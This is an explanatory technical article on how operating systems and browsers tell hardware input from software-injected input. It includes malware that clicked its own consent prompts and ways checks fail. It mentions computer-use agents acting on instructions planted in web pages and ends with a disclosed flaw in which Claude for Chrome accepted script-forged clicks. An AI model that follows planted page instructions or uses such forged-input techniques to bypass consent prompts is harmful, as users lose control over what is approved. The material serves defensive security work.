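# Distinguishing hardware input from synthetic input in operating systems and browsers

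## How input reaches a program and where software can insert it

Both people and programs can generate keystrokes and mouse clicks. Speech-recognition software types what its user dictates, a remote-support tool reproduces a technician's clicks, and a test script may press the same button a thousand times. The program that receives such an event often cannot distinguish it from one that came from a mouse or keyboard. This hardly matters for a text editor, but it matters a good deal for a dialog that asks whether a newly installed program may read the user's passwords.

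Hardware input means events that the operating system receives from a device driver, the low-level software that operates hardware. Synthetic input means events that software creates, at any level from a web page's script to the operating system itself. An injected event is a synthetic event that software inserts into the operating system's input stream, and the system then delivers it like an event from a device. Much synthetic input is never injected. For example, a web page's script can trigger a button's click handler without involving the operating system.

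### The path of one click

According to the documentation of Google's Fuchsia operating system, a mouse is inactive until it has motion, a button press or scrolling to report. It then sends a short report in the format of the USB standard for human interface devices (HID). The report gives movement and the state of the buttons, but it doesn't show whether anyone physically pressed a button. A programmable device that follows the same standard can send the same report, and the later stages will treat it as a mouse.

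Microsoft's *Developing keyboard and mouse HID client drivers* describes the stack of drivers that the report passes through on Windows. The HID class driver takes the report from USB or Bluetooth, a second driver converts it into movement and button commands, and the mouse class driver passes these on to the rest of the system. Hardware makers may add filter drivers to this stack. Microsoft's sample filter has a callback that can delete, transform or insert data between the device's input buffer and the class driver's queue. A click inserted there arrives with nothing to distinguish it from real ones.

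A driver can also present a device that has no hardware behind it. Microsoft's *Write a HID source driver by using Virtual HID Framework (VHF)* explains how to do this for legitimate uses, such as making a phone act as a game controller for a PC. Higher-level programs consume the virtual device's output "just like a real HID device". They can request a container ID to tell one source from another, but the virtual device's driver can supply that ID itself.

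Events from a virtual device therefore fit both definitions given above, because software created them and the operating system received them from a driver. A check that tests only whether a driver delivered the event will accept them. Inserting events this way is difficult because the sample filter and the virtual-device framework both run in the kernel, the most privileged part of the system. An attacker who can load code there seldom needs to fake a click, though someone cheating at a game may.

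The click passes from the drivers to the operating system, where it becomes a message in a single system-wide queue, according to Microsoft's *About Messages and Message Queues*. The system removes messages from this queue one at a time, works out which window each belongs to, and posts it to the queue of the thread (a line of execution within a program) that created that window. The thread fetches the message and has the system call the window procedure, the program's function for responding to messages.

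Ordinary programs inject events at the start of this sequence with the Windows function SendInput. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* calls the function "just a backdoor into the same input mechanism" that the mouse and keyboard drivers use. The components that choose the target window come later in the sequence and handle an injected click like any other. One call can insert a series of events, and Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* states that no input from the user or another program will come between them.

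Windows marks mouse events that software injects at this point. A program can read the mark by installing a low-level hook, a function that Windows calls for each mouse event before the event joins any thread's queue. The event has no destination window yet, according to Microsoft's *Why aren’t low-level hooks injected?* (2005). The record passed to the hook includes an injected flag, a bit that Windows sets if software inserted the event; Microsoft's *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* lists the bit to test. The message that later reaches the window holds the window's identifier, the message type, two parameters, a time and a cursor position, but not the flag, so a window procedure that reads only this message cannot check it.

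Software can also skip the input system and post a message directly to a window's queue. Nothing labels a message posted this way, but it can be easier to detect than an injected event because it leaves no trace in the earlier stages. Microsoft's *You can’t simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited* (2025) describes a customer who tried to control another program with posted keystrokes and got unreliable results. The target program compared the input seen by its keyboard hook with the messages in its queue. Posted messages do not pass through that hook, so the two records did not match. Microsoft's earlier article *Why doesn’t my keyboard hook get called for keyboard messages I manually posted* compares the method to putting a letter in a friend's mailbox by hand and then asking the postal service to confirm the delivery. A program that does not compare the two records will act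 on the forged keystroke.

If the window belongs to a browser, the browser must still pass the click to the page. According to Google's *Input is coming to the Compositor*, Chrome's browser process receives the event first but has only its position, because a separate renderer process handles the contents of the page. The browser process sends the event's type and coordinates to the renderer, where a thread called the compositor checks whether the event fell in a region with event handlers. If it did, the compositor passes the event to the main thread, which runs a hit test to find the element at those coordinates and then calls the page's handlers for that element. Chrome dispatches button presses at once but merges mouse movements until it is about to draw the next frame, so by default a page's handlers run for fewer movements than the mouse reported.

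Software can also insert input through the browser in two ways. A program connected to the DevTools protocol, Chrome's interface for inspecting and controlling the browser from another program, can make the browser generate a click internally, so hooks in the operating system never fire for it. A script in the page can also create a click event and dispatch it to a button. The browser sets the isTrusted property to false on events dispatched by a page's script. A click from SendInput has isTrusted set to true, because the browser dispatches the event itself and the property does not reflect the Windows flag.

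Each check therefore covers only part of the input path. An event inserted before labelling begins looks like hardware input, and an event inserted after a check bypasses it. Anyone relying on a check needs to know where it runs and whether later stages can still access its result.

### The same stages on macOS and Linux

macOS arranges the path in much the same way. In the sequence that Apple's *CGEvent* describes, the device driver creates a low-level event and puts it in the queue of the window server, the process that manages the screen and its windows. The window server turns it into what Apple calls a Quartz event, annotates it and dispatches it to the target process. Apple names three points at which a program may place an event tap, a filter that observes or alters the stream:

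- where hardware events enter the window server;
- where hardware events and remote-control events enter a login session;
- where events already annotated for an application flow towards it.

A program can also post events at a point it chooses, or address them to one application. The rules for posting events have differed from those for observing them. According to Apple's *tapCreate(tap:place:options:eventsOfInterest:callback:userInfo:)*, only root, the account with full control of the machine, can place a tap where events enter the window server. But the demonstration code in Objective-See's *Synthetic Reality* (2018), which a Mac security researcher wrote to show what an ordinary user's program could do, posted mouse movements there.

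The documentation of Wayland, the newer of Linux's two main window systems, describes how input reaches programs under X, the older one. The kernel drives the device and translates its protocol into a common event format called evdev. The X server then determines which window the event affects and sends it to the programs that asked for such events on that window. Here too, software that can pose as a device to the kernel can insert input before any window handling takes place.

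### Why synthetic input exists, and why malware wants it

All of these entry points are deliberate. Apple built event taps for assistive technology, meaning software or devices that let disabled people operate a computer, often by generating input for them. Apple's *Quartz Event Services* calls the taps a "Section 508 enabling technology", after the US law requiring federal agencies to make their technology accessible. Its example is a program for a person with a language impairment that holds back keystrokes, checks them against a dictionary, reads each finished word aloud, and posts the keystrokes to the foreground application only once the user has accepted the word. On Windows, Microsoft's *INPUT structure (winuser.h)* lists handwriting and voice recognition among the purposes of synthetic keyboard input.

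Remote support needs the same facility, because the technician's mouse is attached to a different computer and software on the user's machine has to recreate each click. Testing and automation need it too. Microsoft recommends controlling another program through UI Automation, an interface for operating that program's controls, and suggests SendInput where the program supports UI Automation poorly.

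An operating system can't remove synthetic input without shutting out some of its users, but accepting it everywhere undermines consent prompts, the system dialogs that ask the user to allow a program something sensitive, such as reading stored passwords or learning the computer's location. The design relies on someone other than the requesting program answering the prompt. If the program can click "Allow" itself, the prompt protects nothing, and because one operating system guards many resources with prompts, a single technique can bypass all of them. Objective-See therefore calls the user interface "the single point of failure".

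Mac malware was using synthetic input to get past security prompts by 2011. DevilRobber, which appeared that year, used a few scripted commands to get past the prompt that guards the keychain, the Mac's store of passwords, and then copied the contents. The adware Genieo located a warning about browser extensions on the screen and posted a mouse movement, a press and a release there to approve its own installation. FruitFly, discovered in 2017 after going unnoticed for about a decade, let a remote operator dismiss keychain prompts manually. Later versions of macOS block all three methods.

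### Device, person and intention

A consent prompt requires a guarantee that the user meant to say yes. The checks along the input path establish something much narrower, and discussions often confuse the two. It helps to ask separately whether a device sent the event, whether a person caused it, and whether that person intended its effect, because the answers can differ even in ordinary cases.

| Event | Did a device send it? | Did a person cause it? | Did that person intend its effect? |
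|---|---|---|---|
| The user clicks a button and means to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speech software types a dictated sentence | No | Yes | Yes |
| A support technician clicks from another computer | Not one on this computer | Yes, but not the user | Yes, the technician did |
| A programmed USB gadget types commands | Yes | Nobody at the keyboard | Not the user |
| The user clicks a decoy that hides a different button | Yes | Yes | No |
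| Adware clicks "Allow" on its own prompt | No | No | No |

Refusing all synthetic input would block legitimate uses like the one in the dictation row, where software created the keystrokes but everything a protection should check is in order. The decoy row shows that a hardware click doesn't always mean consent. This trick is known in web security as clickjacking, and even a perfect check for hardware input would allow it.

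"Caused" is also less precise than it appears in the table. A person who writes a script on Monday has in some sense caused the click that it makes on Friday, and whether that counts depends on what the protection is for. The word is hardest to apply to computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a graphical interface by choosing clicks and keystrokes for software to carry out. Typically the model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a left click at given coordinates, and a program around the model performs the action through SendInput, the DevTools protocol or some other route. The click is synthetic whether the model was following the user's request or an instruction that somebody planted in a web page it was reading.

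### Labelling, refusing and restricting

Operating systems and browsers defend against unwanted synthetic input in three ways, and they often combine them.

Operating systems and browsers can label an input event and let the receiving program decide whether to accept it, as Windows does with the injected flag and browsers do with isTrusted. Labelling doesn't break software that relies on synthetic input, and a program can accept dictated text in a letter but reject an injected click on a payment button. However, the label helps only programs that check it, and only against input inserted at or above the point where the system applies it.

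The system can instead refuse synthetic events at sensitive targets. macOS High Sierra (2017) did this for certain security prompts. If a program without the necessary permission sent a synthetic click to one of them, the system blocked the click and logged that the sender was "prohibited from synthesizing events". Dictation and automation still work everywhere else. The drawback is that someone has to maintain a complete list of sensitive targets, and Apple missed some. Objective-See found that High Sierra's prompts for location, contacts and calendars still accepted synthetic clicks.

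An operating system can also restrict which programs may insert events. macOS Mojave, released in 2018, ignores synthetic events from any application that lacks the user's permission. Objective-See expected this change to break many legitimate applications but still thought it was right. Windows has a milder rule. It gives each process an integrity level, which ranks how much the system trusts it, and lets a program inject input only into programs at an equal or lower level. This stops an ordinary program from clicking inside an administrator's tool, but not inside other ordinary programs.

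Under a restriction of this kind, the user approves a program once rather than approving each click. If the program is a dictation tool or a computer-use agent, the permission covers the clicks the user asked for as well as those the program makes by mistake or under someone else's direction.

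## Checking for injected input on Windows

A Windows program can check whether software inserted a keystroke or click by installing a low-level hook and testing one bit of the record that Windows passes to the hook. The code is short, but it is harder to know when the hook will fail to run and what result to expect in common cases that Microsoft has not documented, such as Remote Desktop.

### Reading the flag

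The program first calls SetWindowsHookEx, asking for a keyboard hook (WH_KEYBOARD_LL) or a mouse hook (WH_MOUSE_LL) and supplying a function of its own, the hook procedure. According to Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc function*, Windows calls this procedure by sending a message to the thread that installed the hook, so that thread needs a message loop, the cycle in which a Windows program fetches messages and handles them. The call supplies a pointer to a record containing the key's code, a time stamp and a field named flags. A minimal procedure in C looks like this:

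```
LRESULT CALLBACK OnKey(int code, WPARAM wParam, LPARAM lParam)
{
    if (code == HC_ACTION) {
        KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT *k = (KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT *)lParam;
        BOOL injected  = (k->flags & 0x10) != 0;
        BOOL fromLower = (k->flags & 0x02) != 0;
        /* note the result and return quickly */
    }
    return CallNextHookEx(NULL, code, wParam, lParam);
}
```

The last line passes the event to any other hooks. To discard it, the procedure returns a nonzero value instead, which stops the event from reaching the remaining hooks and the target window.

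Keyboard and mouse events use different bits. Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* gives the keyboard layout, and the mouse record has a shorter list of its own:

| Value | In a keyboard event | In a mouse event |
|---|---|---|
| 0x01 | Extended key, such as a function key | Injected |
| 0x02 | Injected from a lower integrity level | Injected from a lower integrity level |
| 0x10 | Injected | No documented meaning |
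| 0x20 | Alt key is down | No documented meaning |
| 0x80 | Key release (without it, a press) | No documented meaning |

The 0x02 bit marks an event injected by a process running at a lower integrity level. Microsoft does not specify which process it is being compared with, but the one that installed the hook seems most likely.

A keyboard event whose flags field holds 0x90 is an injected key release. The value is 0x80, which means the key went up, plus 0x10, which means software inserted the event. A value of 0x12 is 0x10 plus 0x02, and the 0x02 bit means the software was running at a lower integrity level. The 0x80 bit is not set, so the key went down.

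Comparing the whole field with 0x10 would miss both of these events, so the code above isolates each bit with a bitwise AND. Windows always sets the 0x10 bit on a keyboard event when it sets 0x02, so testing that bit alone catches every flagged keystroke. A programmer can easily use the mouse values for the keyboard by mistake, and a program that tests keyboard events for 0x01 will report a person's press of an extended key as injected and miss an injected letter.

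The injected flag describes a single event, but a keyboard shortcut consists of several. Microsoft warns that SendInput does not reset keys that are already down, so if a program injects a V while the user is holding Ctrl, the window receives a paste command in which only the Ctrl came from the keyboard. Code that checks shortcuts for injected input therefore has to check every key in the combination.

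The injected bit is much older than integrity levels. *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT*, a copy of the reference page for Windows NT 4.0 Service Pack 3, lists it but marks bit 1, now the lower-integrity bit, as reserved. The same page describes another field, dwExtraInfo, as extra information from the driver or from keybd_event, an older function for injecting keystrokes. An automation tool can put a number there to recognise its own keystrokes, but other software can't use that number to prove where a keystroke came from, since another program can send the same one.

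### Why the hook runs so early

A low-level hook filters input before the window manager has chosen a window to receive it, so there is no receiving process in which to run the hook procedure. Windows instead switches to the process that installed the hook, runs the procedure there and switches back. It does this for every event, which adds substantial overhead, as Microsoft warns.

Because the hook procedure runs this early, a program can use it to discard an injected click before anything responds to it. But the procedure also receives input meant for every other program. When a click reaches the program's own window as an ordinary message, the message doesn't include the flag, so the program has to match it with the earlier hook record. The record's time stamp helps because it equals the one GetMessageTime returns for the message. SendInput can insert many events in one call, though, so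 the time stamp alone may not identify the right record.

If another program installs a hook after the checking program does, the newer hook runs first and can act on an event before the check. Sullivan, in *Keyboard Filter Driver. Identify 'injected' input?* (2016), described this problem in a program that, unlike a security check, used the flag to discard keystrokes from the physical keyboard and let injected ones through. It worked until a customer started another program with its own hook. The customer's hot keys then fired before Sullivan's program could suppress them.

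Sullivan asked whether a keyboard filter driver could tell the two kinds of event apart instead. Other driver developers replied that SendInput events never pass through the keyboard driver, and that the driver's records have no marker for injected input. A filter driver would therefore receive only input that came through the driver stack. They added that the filter would be absent in a Remote Desktop session, which makes it a poor choice for a program also used remotely.

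### What the timeout means for a security check

Windows holds each keystroke until the hook procedure returns, so it limits how long the procedure may take. The LowLevelHooksTimeout registry value sets the limit, which cannot exceed one second since Windows 10 version 1709. If the procedure takes longer, Windows passes the event to the next hook, and an injected keystroke can then reach its target before the check has finished.

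Repeated delays are worse, because Windows 7 and later may remove the hook altogether, and Microsoft warns that the program has no way to detect this. In *global hooks getting lost on windows 7*, Microsoft support engineer Campos Magencio describes a customer whose keyboard and mouse hooks kept disappearing when the processor was busy. Campos Magencio found that Windows 7 allowed each call 300 milliseconds and removed the hook at the eleventh timeout. Reinstalling the hooks every few minutes did not help, and the customer had to restart the application to get them back.

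This failure may be tolerable in a hook that only counts keystrokes, but it is a serious weakness in a security check, because once the hook is gone, injected input passes just as hardware input does. The customer's hooks disappeared under ordinary load, but any program can keep a processor busy, so an attacker might be able to cause the same failure on purpose.

A program that reinstalls its hook automatically needs to do so from a thread that runs a message loop and stays alive. Microsoft's *Low-level hooks have thread affinity* (2015) describes a testing tool with a watchdog that reinstalled the mouse hook when it seemed to be gone. The watchdog did this from a thread pool, a set of worker threads that Windows starts and stops on demand. The installation call succeeded, but the new hook never fired. Worker threads don't usually run a message loop, and Windows may end an idle one, which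 removes the hook.

The article recommends copying each event to another thread for any slow work and returning at once. This suits a program that only observes input. A program that blocks injected input must decide before the hook procedure returns, but testing one bit takes almost no time, so it can do that inside the procedure and leave logging or analysis for later. Even a very short procedure may miss its deadline if a busy processor does not run the hook's thread in time.

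If the hook disappears, a program that accepts all clicks except those the hook has identified as injected will let everything through. A program that accepts a click only after the hook has recorded a matching event without the flag will instead stop responding to clicks. This is annoying, but the user will notice it, and no unchecked clicks will get through.

### Why Microsoft recommends raw input, and what it leaves out

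In most cases where a developer might use a low-level hook, Microsoft recommends monitoring raw input instead. A program registers for a class of device, such as keyboards, and Windows sends it a WM_INPUT message for each piece of input, with the device's data largely uninterpreted (Microsoft, *Raw Input Overview*). The program can receive these messages while another program is in the foreground.

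A program that uses raw input reads a copy of the input in its own time, so it doesn't delay anyone's typing and Windows has no reason to stop sending it input. Campos Magencio's customer switched to raw input and the problem went away. However, raw input only lets a program observe input. A reader of his post wanted to stop the Enter key from reaching an application and found that raw input couldn't do it.

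Raw input also has no injected flag. Its nearest equivalent is a handle that identifies the device that produced the data, so a program can distinguish two mice plugged into the same computer. According to an older version of Microsoft's documentation, this handle can be null when an application inserts input through SendInput. Akyuz quoted that sentence in a 2016 comment on the Stack Overflow question *detect if keyboard or mouse events are triggered by a software*, but Microsoft had already removed it, and Akyuz did not know why.

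In its current description of the record, Microsoft does not mention SendInput, but it states that the handle can be zero for input from a precision touchpad, the kind built into many laptops. A program that treats a zero handle as evidence of injection could therefore reject real touchpad input.

A valid handle is also weak evidence of hardware input, because it identifies an entry in Windows' list of devices, and software can create such an entry. Microsoft (2022) published code to count the keyboards attached to a PC and found that the raw input list included phantom ones. Filtering by device description removed some, but one virtual keyboard remained on the author's machine, and one of his real keyboards reported its type as unknown.

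### Asking where the current message came from

Since Windows 8, a program has been able to ask about an input message directly, without a hook. The function is GetCurrentInputMessageSource, and Microsoft describes its result as a device type and an origin. The device type may be keyboard, mouse, touch, pen or touchpad. The origin is the part that matters here, and Microsoft defines four values for it:

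- hardware (1), for a message from a device, or one injected by a program with UIAccess;
- injected (2), for a message that a program without UIAccess inserted through SendInput;
- system (4), for a message that Windows itself injected;
- unavailable (0), where Windows has not identified the source.

This avoids the matching problem because the program gets the source of the message it is handling. It also avoids the timeout because it doesn't delay other programs' input.

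Windows also classifies input as "hardware" when it is injected by a program with UIAccess, a privilege that lets assistive technology operate windows belonging to more trusted processes. A developer requests UIAccess in the program's manifest, a file of declarations that accompanies the program. Windows grants the request only if the program also has a digital signature, according to Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program* (2012), and is in a protected location such as the Program Files folder, according to Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies*.

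If a screen reader with UIAccess calls SendInput, the hook record has the injected bit set, as it does for injected events from any process, but GetCurrentInputMessageSource reports the input as hardware. Microsoft evidently wanted ordinary programs to accept input from approved assistive technology without special handling. A hardware result therefore shows only that the input came from a device or a program with UIAccess.

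### Posted messages, the on-screen keyboard and Remote Desktop

The documentation only partly describes what each check reports for several common sources of input. "Not stated" below means that Microsoft's reference pages for the check do not cover the case.

| Source of the input | Low-level hook | GetCurrentInputMessageSource | Raw input device handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical device | Injected bit clear | Hardware | The device, but can be zero for a precision touchpad |
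| SendInput, ordinary program | Injected bit set | Injected | Not stated; older documentation allowed null |
| SendInput, program with UIAccess | Injected bit set | Hardware | Not stated; older documentation allowed null |
| Message posted to a window | Hook does not run | Not stated | Not stated; no raw input is likely, since posting bypasses the input system |
| On-screen keyboard | Not stated | Not stated; hardware if it uses SendInput with UIAccess | Not stated |
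| Remote Desktop | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; one developer found no devices listed |

Posted messages are the easiest to misjudge, because a program that looks only for flagged events will find none and may conclude that nothing was injected. Raymond Chen's *Why doesn’t my keyboard hook get called for keyboard messages* (2015) explains that the window manager doesn't detect fake input messages or try to reconstruct the key presses that would have led to them. A program can check a message against other information, for instance by asking Windows whether the key is actually down, but forging more of the evidence can sometimes defeat such a test. In a comment on Microsoft's 2025 article about posted keystrokes, a reader described an application that accepted them only when it had keyboard focus. He sent it a false message that it had gained focus, and it accepted his keystrokes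 in the background.

GetCurrentInputMessageSource might catch posted messages, but its documentation does not mention them. It covers only the related case of SendMessage, which delivers a message and waits for the reply. The device type is "unavailable" until that call returns. Microsoft's *GetMessageSource (Windows CE 5.0)* does cover posted messages. It says that on Windows CE, Microsoft's old system for small devices, the function identifies posted keyboard messages as software input but treats keystrokes synthesized with keybd_event as hardware input. On current Windows, accepting only the "hardware" origin is safer than rejecting only "injected", which would let through messages whose source Windows has not identified.

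The on-screen keyboard is an accessibility tool built into Windows, and a person who can't use a physical keyboard may depend on it for every keystroke. Its purpose suggests that it sends keys through SendInput with UIAccess. If so, the hook will report them as injected, while GetCurrentInputMessageSource will report them as hardware input. Microsoft's user guide does not cover this. Touchscreen PCs have a separate touch keyboard. Microsoft instructs programs that use the keyboard hook to decode the touch keyboard's input, so that input does reach the hook, but the instruction does not mention the injected bit.

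With Remote Desktop, the user's keyboard and mouse are attached to another computer. The client program sends their data over the network, and the receiving computer uses it to "inject input as needed", according to *1.3.5 Keyboard and Mouse Input*, part of Microsoft's specification for the protocol. Because the specification describes a network protocol, its use of "inject" doesn't establish that a hook will show the injected bit. Raw input may not help either. On the forum where Sullivan had asked his question, Nathan reported that the raw input device list was always empty in a Remote Desktop session, even though other Windows interfaces could still reach his virtual device.

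Anyone who relies on one of these undocumented results for protection has to test it on each version of Windows they support, and a later update could change it without contradicting Microsoft's documentation. Testing matters most for Remote Desktop, where a wrong guess either blocks input from everyone who works remotely or accepts any input sent over the connection.

### What Windows does with the flag

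Windows keeps track of which input came from SendInput but makes little use of that information. One use is a system setting that controls whether this input counts as activity for the screen saver. Posted messages do not count. In *Simulating input via WM_CHAR messages may fake out the recipient*, Raymond Chen (2011) answered a developer whose test program typed into Notepad by posting messages, and whose screen saver started after a minute anyway.

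Otherwise, Windows leaves it to each program's developer to reject injected clicks. The protections that don't depend on the developer, such as the integrity rule and the separate desktop for administrator prompts, block software from reaching the target and don't check the flag.

A set flag reliably shows that software inserted the event, but it doesn't distinguish dictation software from malware. A missing flag is weaker evidence that the input came from hardware, because input from a virtual device can arrive unflagged. Rejecting flagged events makes most sense where few users have a legitimate reason to inject input, as in a competitive game. A program that has to serve disabled users may do better with GetCurrentInputMessageSource, whose "hardware" category includes input from assistive technology with UIAccess. The developer must then be willing to trust every program with that privilege.

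## Checking whether a browser event came from the user

A web page can check the origin of a click much more easily than a Windows program can. Browsers label the click's origin in the event's isTrusted property, so the code that handles the click can read it directly, without a hook or a second record to match. Browsers also keep a separate record, called user activation, of whether the user has interacted with the page, and they check it before letting a script do things like open a pop-up window.

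### What isTrusted reports

The DOM Standard, the specification that browsers follow for events, defines the property in a single line, which Bun's *Event.isTrusted* repeats. The property is true for an event "dispatched by the user agent, and false otherwise". "User agent" is the standards' term for a browser, and dispatching an event means sending it to the handlers that are waiting for it. The check takes one line at the top of a handler:

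```
button.addEventListener("click", (event) => {
    if (!event.isTrusted) return;
    startPayment();
});
```

The dispatchEvent method sets an event's isTrusted property to false before sending the event. A script can therefore create a click with any coordinates and button state and send it to a button, but it can't make the click trusted. If the script saves a real click and sends it again later, isTrusted will be false for that click too.

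Scripts have other ways to make events happen, and the results are less tidy:

| What happens | Event | isTrusted | Did the user do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user clicks a button | click | true | Yes |
| A script calls button.dispatchEvent(new MouseEvent("click")) | click | false | No |
| A script calls button.click() | click | false | No |
| A script calls field.focus() | focus | true | No |
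| A script calls form.requestSubmit() | submit | true | No |

A script can cause a trusted event by calling focus() or requestSubmit(). The call asks the browser to move the keyboard focus or submit the form, and the browser dispatches its own event to report this. JetBrains' *isTrusted* lists focus() among the methods that produce a true value. The DOM Standard makes an exception for click(), which produces a false value even though the browser also creates and dispatches that event. A true isTrusted value therefore means that the browser dispatched the event, often but not always because of something the user did.

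In a form, a script can cause a trusted event. If it calls click() on a submit button, the click event is untrusted, but the browser still submits the form, and the submit event that follows is trusted. Clicks are unusual in that scripted ones still trigger the browser's normal action, such as following a link or ticking a box. A scripted key press doesn't type a letter. A developer who checks isTrusted only in the submit handler will therefore accept the scripted submission. It is better to check isTrusted on the click and refuse any submission that doesn't follow a trusted click. People who press Enter in a text field can still submit the form, because the browser then dispatches a trusted click on the submit button.

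An event's `isTrusted` property is also true for clicks that software inserted before the browser dispatched the event, whether through SendInput or an automation interface such as the DevTools protocol.

The isTrusted property gives a page little protection against other scripts running in it. Such a script doesn't need to forge a click if it can call a function such as startPayment() directly. If it runs before the page registers its handlers, it can also replace addEventListener with its own version and pass those handlers an imitation event with isTrusted set to true. The website's server can't check isTrusted at all, because it receives only a network request, which a script can send without a click.

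A browser extension can check an event's origin more reliably than a script in the page can. An extension's content script, the part that works inside a web page, runs in a separate JavaScript environment. It shares the page's buttons and text fields and receives their events, but it doesn't share the page's variables or functions. A script in the page therefore can't call the extension's event handler directly or tamper with its copy of addEventListener. To make the handler run, the page's script has to dispatch an event, which the browser labels as untrusted.

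### How the property got its present meaning

Firefox had isTrusted before Chrome did, but in a form that a page could fake. According to a comment from the early 2010s in Mozilla's bug tracker, Firefox defined the property on the event prototype, the shared object from which every event inherits its properties, and left it configurable. By redefining it there, a script could change its value for every event on the page. The commenter suggested replacing the property with a method, document.isTrustedEvent(event), preferably one that scripts couldn't reconfigure. The DOM Standard kept the property and made it "unforgeable", meaning that each event has its own copy, which scripts can't redefine.

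That settled who could set isTrusted, but people still disagreed about what its value should mean. In a 2014 bug discussion at the W3C, the web's main standards body, one participant raised the resize event. A browser fires this event when the user drags the edge of a window. It was less clear what value isTrusted should have when a script resizes a frame inside the page, or when a frame changes size because the user resized the window around it.

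Arkadiusz Michalski replied that two values were too few to describe where an event came from. He proposed adding a read-only property with a code for each kind of origin. Events a script constructed would get one code, and events caused by a script calling a method such as focus() or submit() would get another. This would have let a handler tell a scripted focus event from one caused by the Tab key. The DOM Standard didn't adopt the proposal, and a handler still can't get that information from the event.

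Chrome was late to support the property. In January 2012 Eric Seidel submitted a patch to add it to WebKit, the browser engine that Safari uses and that Chrome used at the time. The patch made WebKit pass two more of the tests that Microsoft published for checking browsers against the standards. Chrome still lacked the property in June 2015, when *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Buchanan, 2015) proposed adding it, mainly for extensions.

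The extension Buchanan had in mind was Password Alert, which Google made to warn people who type their Google password into another site. It watches keystrokes, so it needed to distinguish the user's keystrokes from those generated by a script in the page. Otherwise a phishing page could, for example, mix scripted keystrokes with the typed ones so that the sequence no longer matched the password. The isTrusted property works well for keystrokes because a page's script has no method that produces trusted key events, as focus() does for focus events. However, Buchanan's summary describes isTrusted as true when "the event was generated by a user action". A developer who relies on that description will mistake a scripted focus or submit event for a user action.

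### How user activation works

The isTrusted property describes one event. Browsers often have to decide about something that a script does afterwards, outside any event handler. A page might respond to a click by asking its server for an address and then open that address in a new window, by which time the click handler has finished. If browsers let scripts open windows whenever they liked, every page could fill the screen with advertisements. User activation lets the browser allow the first case and block the second:

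1. The user presses a key or a mouse button, or lifts a finger from a touchscreen.
2. Before dispatching the event to the page, the browser stores the current time as the window's last activation timestamp.
3. When a script calls a restricted feature, the browser compares the timestamp with the current time, and refuses if the window lacks the activation that the feature needs.
4. Some features then consume the activation, so that the script can't use it again.

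Under the HTML Standard, the events that count are trusted keydown, mousedown, touchend, pointerdown (for a mouse) and pointerup (for a finger or pen) events. Pressing Escape or a shortcut reserved for the browser doesn't count. Neither does moving the mouse or turning its wheel, which people may do without meaning to interact with the page, according to *Sticky activation* on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers. Focus and submit events don't count either, so a script gains nothing here by causing one. Gamepad buttons aren't on the list, though in July Jesup (2026) proposed changing the Gamepad specification to tie them to the same system.

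Activation has two forms. Transient activation means that the user interacted recently, and sticky activation means that the user has interacted at some point since the page loaded. One timestamp is enough for both. Let *t* be the timestamp, *now* the current time and *d* the length of time for which transient activation lasts. The two tests are:

- transient activation: *t* ≤ *now* < *t* + *d*
- sticky activation: *t* ≤ *now*

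The timestamp can also hold two special values, according to the HTML Standard as quoted in the source code of Servo, an open-source browser engine. Before the first interaction, *t* is positive infinity, and both tests fail because no time is later than that. When a feature consumes the activation, the browser sets *t* to negative infinity, which keeps a record that the user has interacted with the page but stops the interaction from counting as recent. The sticky test passes because any time is later than negative infinity, but the transient test fails because adding a few seconds to negative infinity still gives negative infinity.

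Suppose *d* is five seconds and the user presses the mouse button 100 seconds after the page loads. At 102 seconds, a script calls `window.open()`. This is within five seconds of the press, so the browser opens the window and consumes the activation. A second call at 103 seconds fails, even though the five seconds have not passed. At 160 seconds, the page tries to play a video with sound, and the browser allows it because this needs only sticky activation.

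Under the HTML Standard, each browser chooses *d*, which is expected to be at most a few seconds, short enough for the user to connect the interaction with its result. Firefox keeps the value in a preference. Mozilla's *User activation test* reads that preference and sets its own timeout one second longer, so the test doesn't depend on a fixed number. Web developers can't rely on a fixed duration either, and the activation may expire while a page waits for a slow server before opening a window.

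The specifications for different features ask for different things:

| Feature | Activation needed | Does using it consume the activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a pop-up with window.open() | Transient | Yes |
| Opening the system's share menu with navigator.share() | Transient | Yes |
| Asking to capture the screen with getDisplayMedia() | Transient | No |
| Starting a video with sound automatically | Sticky | No |
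| Making a phone vibrate with navigator.vibrate() | Sticky | No |
| Warning a user who tries to leave the page | Sticky | No |

Activation doesn't replace the permission system. A page with transient activation may request screen capture, but the user still has to agree and choose what to share.

Pages often contain frames from other sites, such as advertisements, so the browser has to decide which frames a click activates. According to WebKit's *The User Activation API*, a click in the main page also activates frames from the same origin (roughly, the same site address) but not frames from elsewhere, so an advertiser's frame can't use a click on the article around it. A click inside that frame gives transient activation to the frame, the page that contains it, and any other frames from the frame's own origin. Consuming transient activation clears it from the whole page and every frame in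 it, which prevents several frames from each opening a pop-up from a single click.

The property navigator.userActivation.isActive is true during transient activation, and hasBeenActive is true once the page has sticky activation. Developers mostly use these properties to avoid requests that would fail. MDN's examples check isActive before requesting media playback and hasBeenActive before starting an animation automatically.

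These properties are a poor substitute for isTrusted in a click handler. Chrome used to try to trace whether a user's action had led to a particular call, but its developers found the tracing too complex and replaced it with the timestamp in early 2019. The new system is easier for browsers to agree on, but it establishes only that the user did something in the window a moment ago. If somebody clicks "Play" and a script then opens an unrelated advertisement, the browser allows it. A script can also wait for a real click anywhere on the page and dispatch a forged one a tenth of a second later. In the forged click's handler, isActive is true but isTrusted is false.

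### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security disclosed that Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic, did not check isTrusted on click events. The extension therefore accepted clicks made by scripts on claude.ai, Anthropic's own site, as requests from the user. It lets Anthropic's Claude model read and operate websites using accounts the user is already signed in to.

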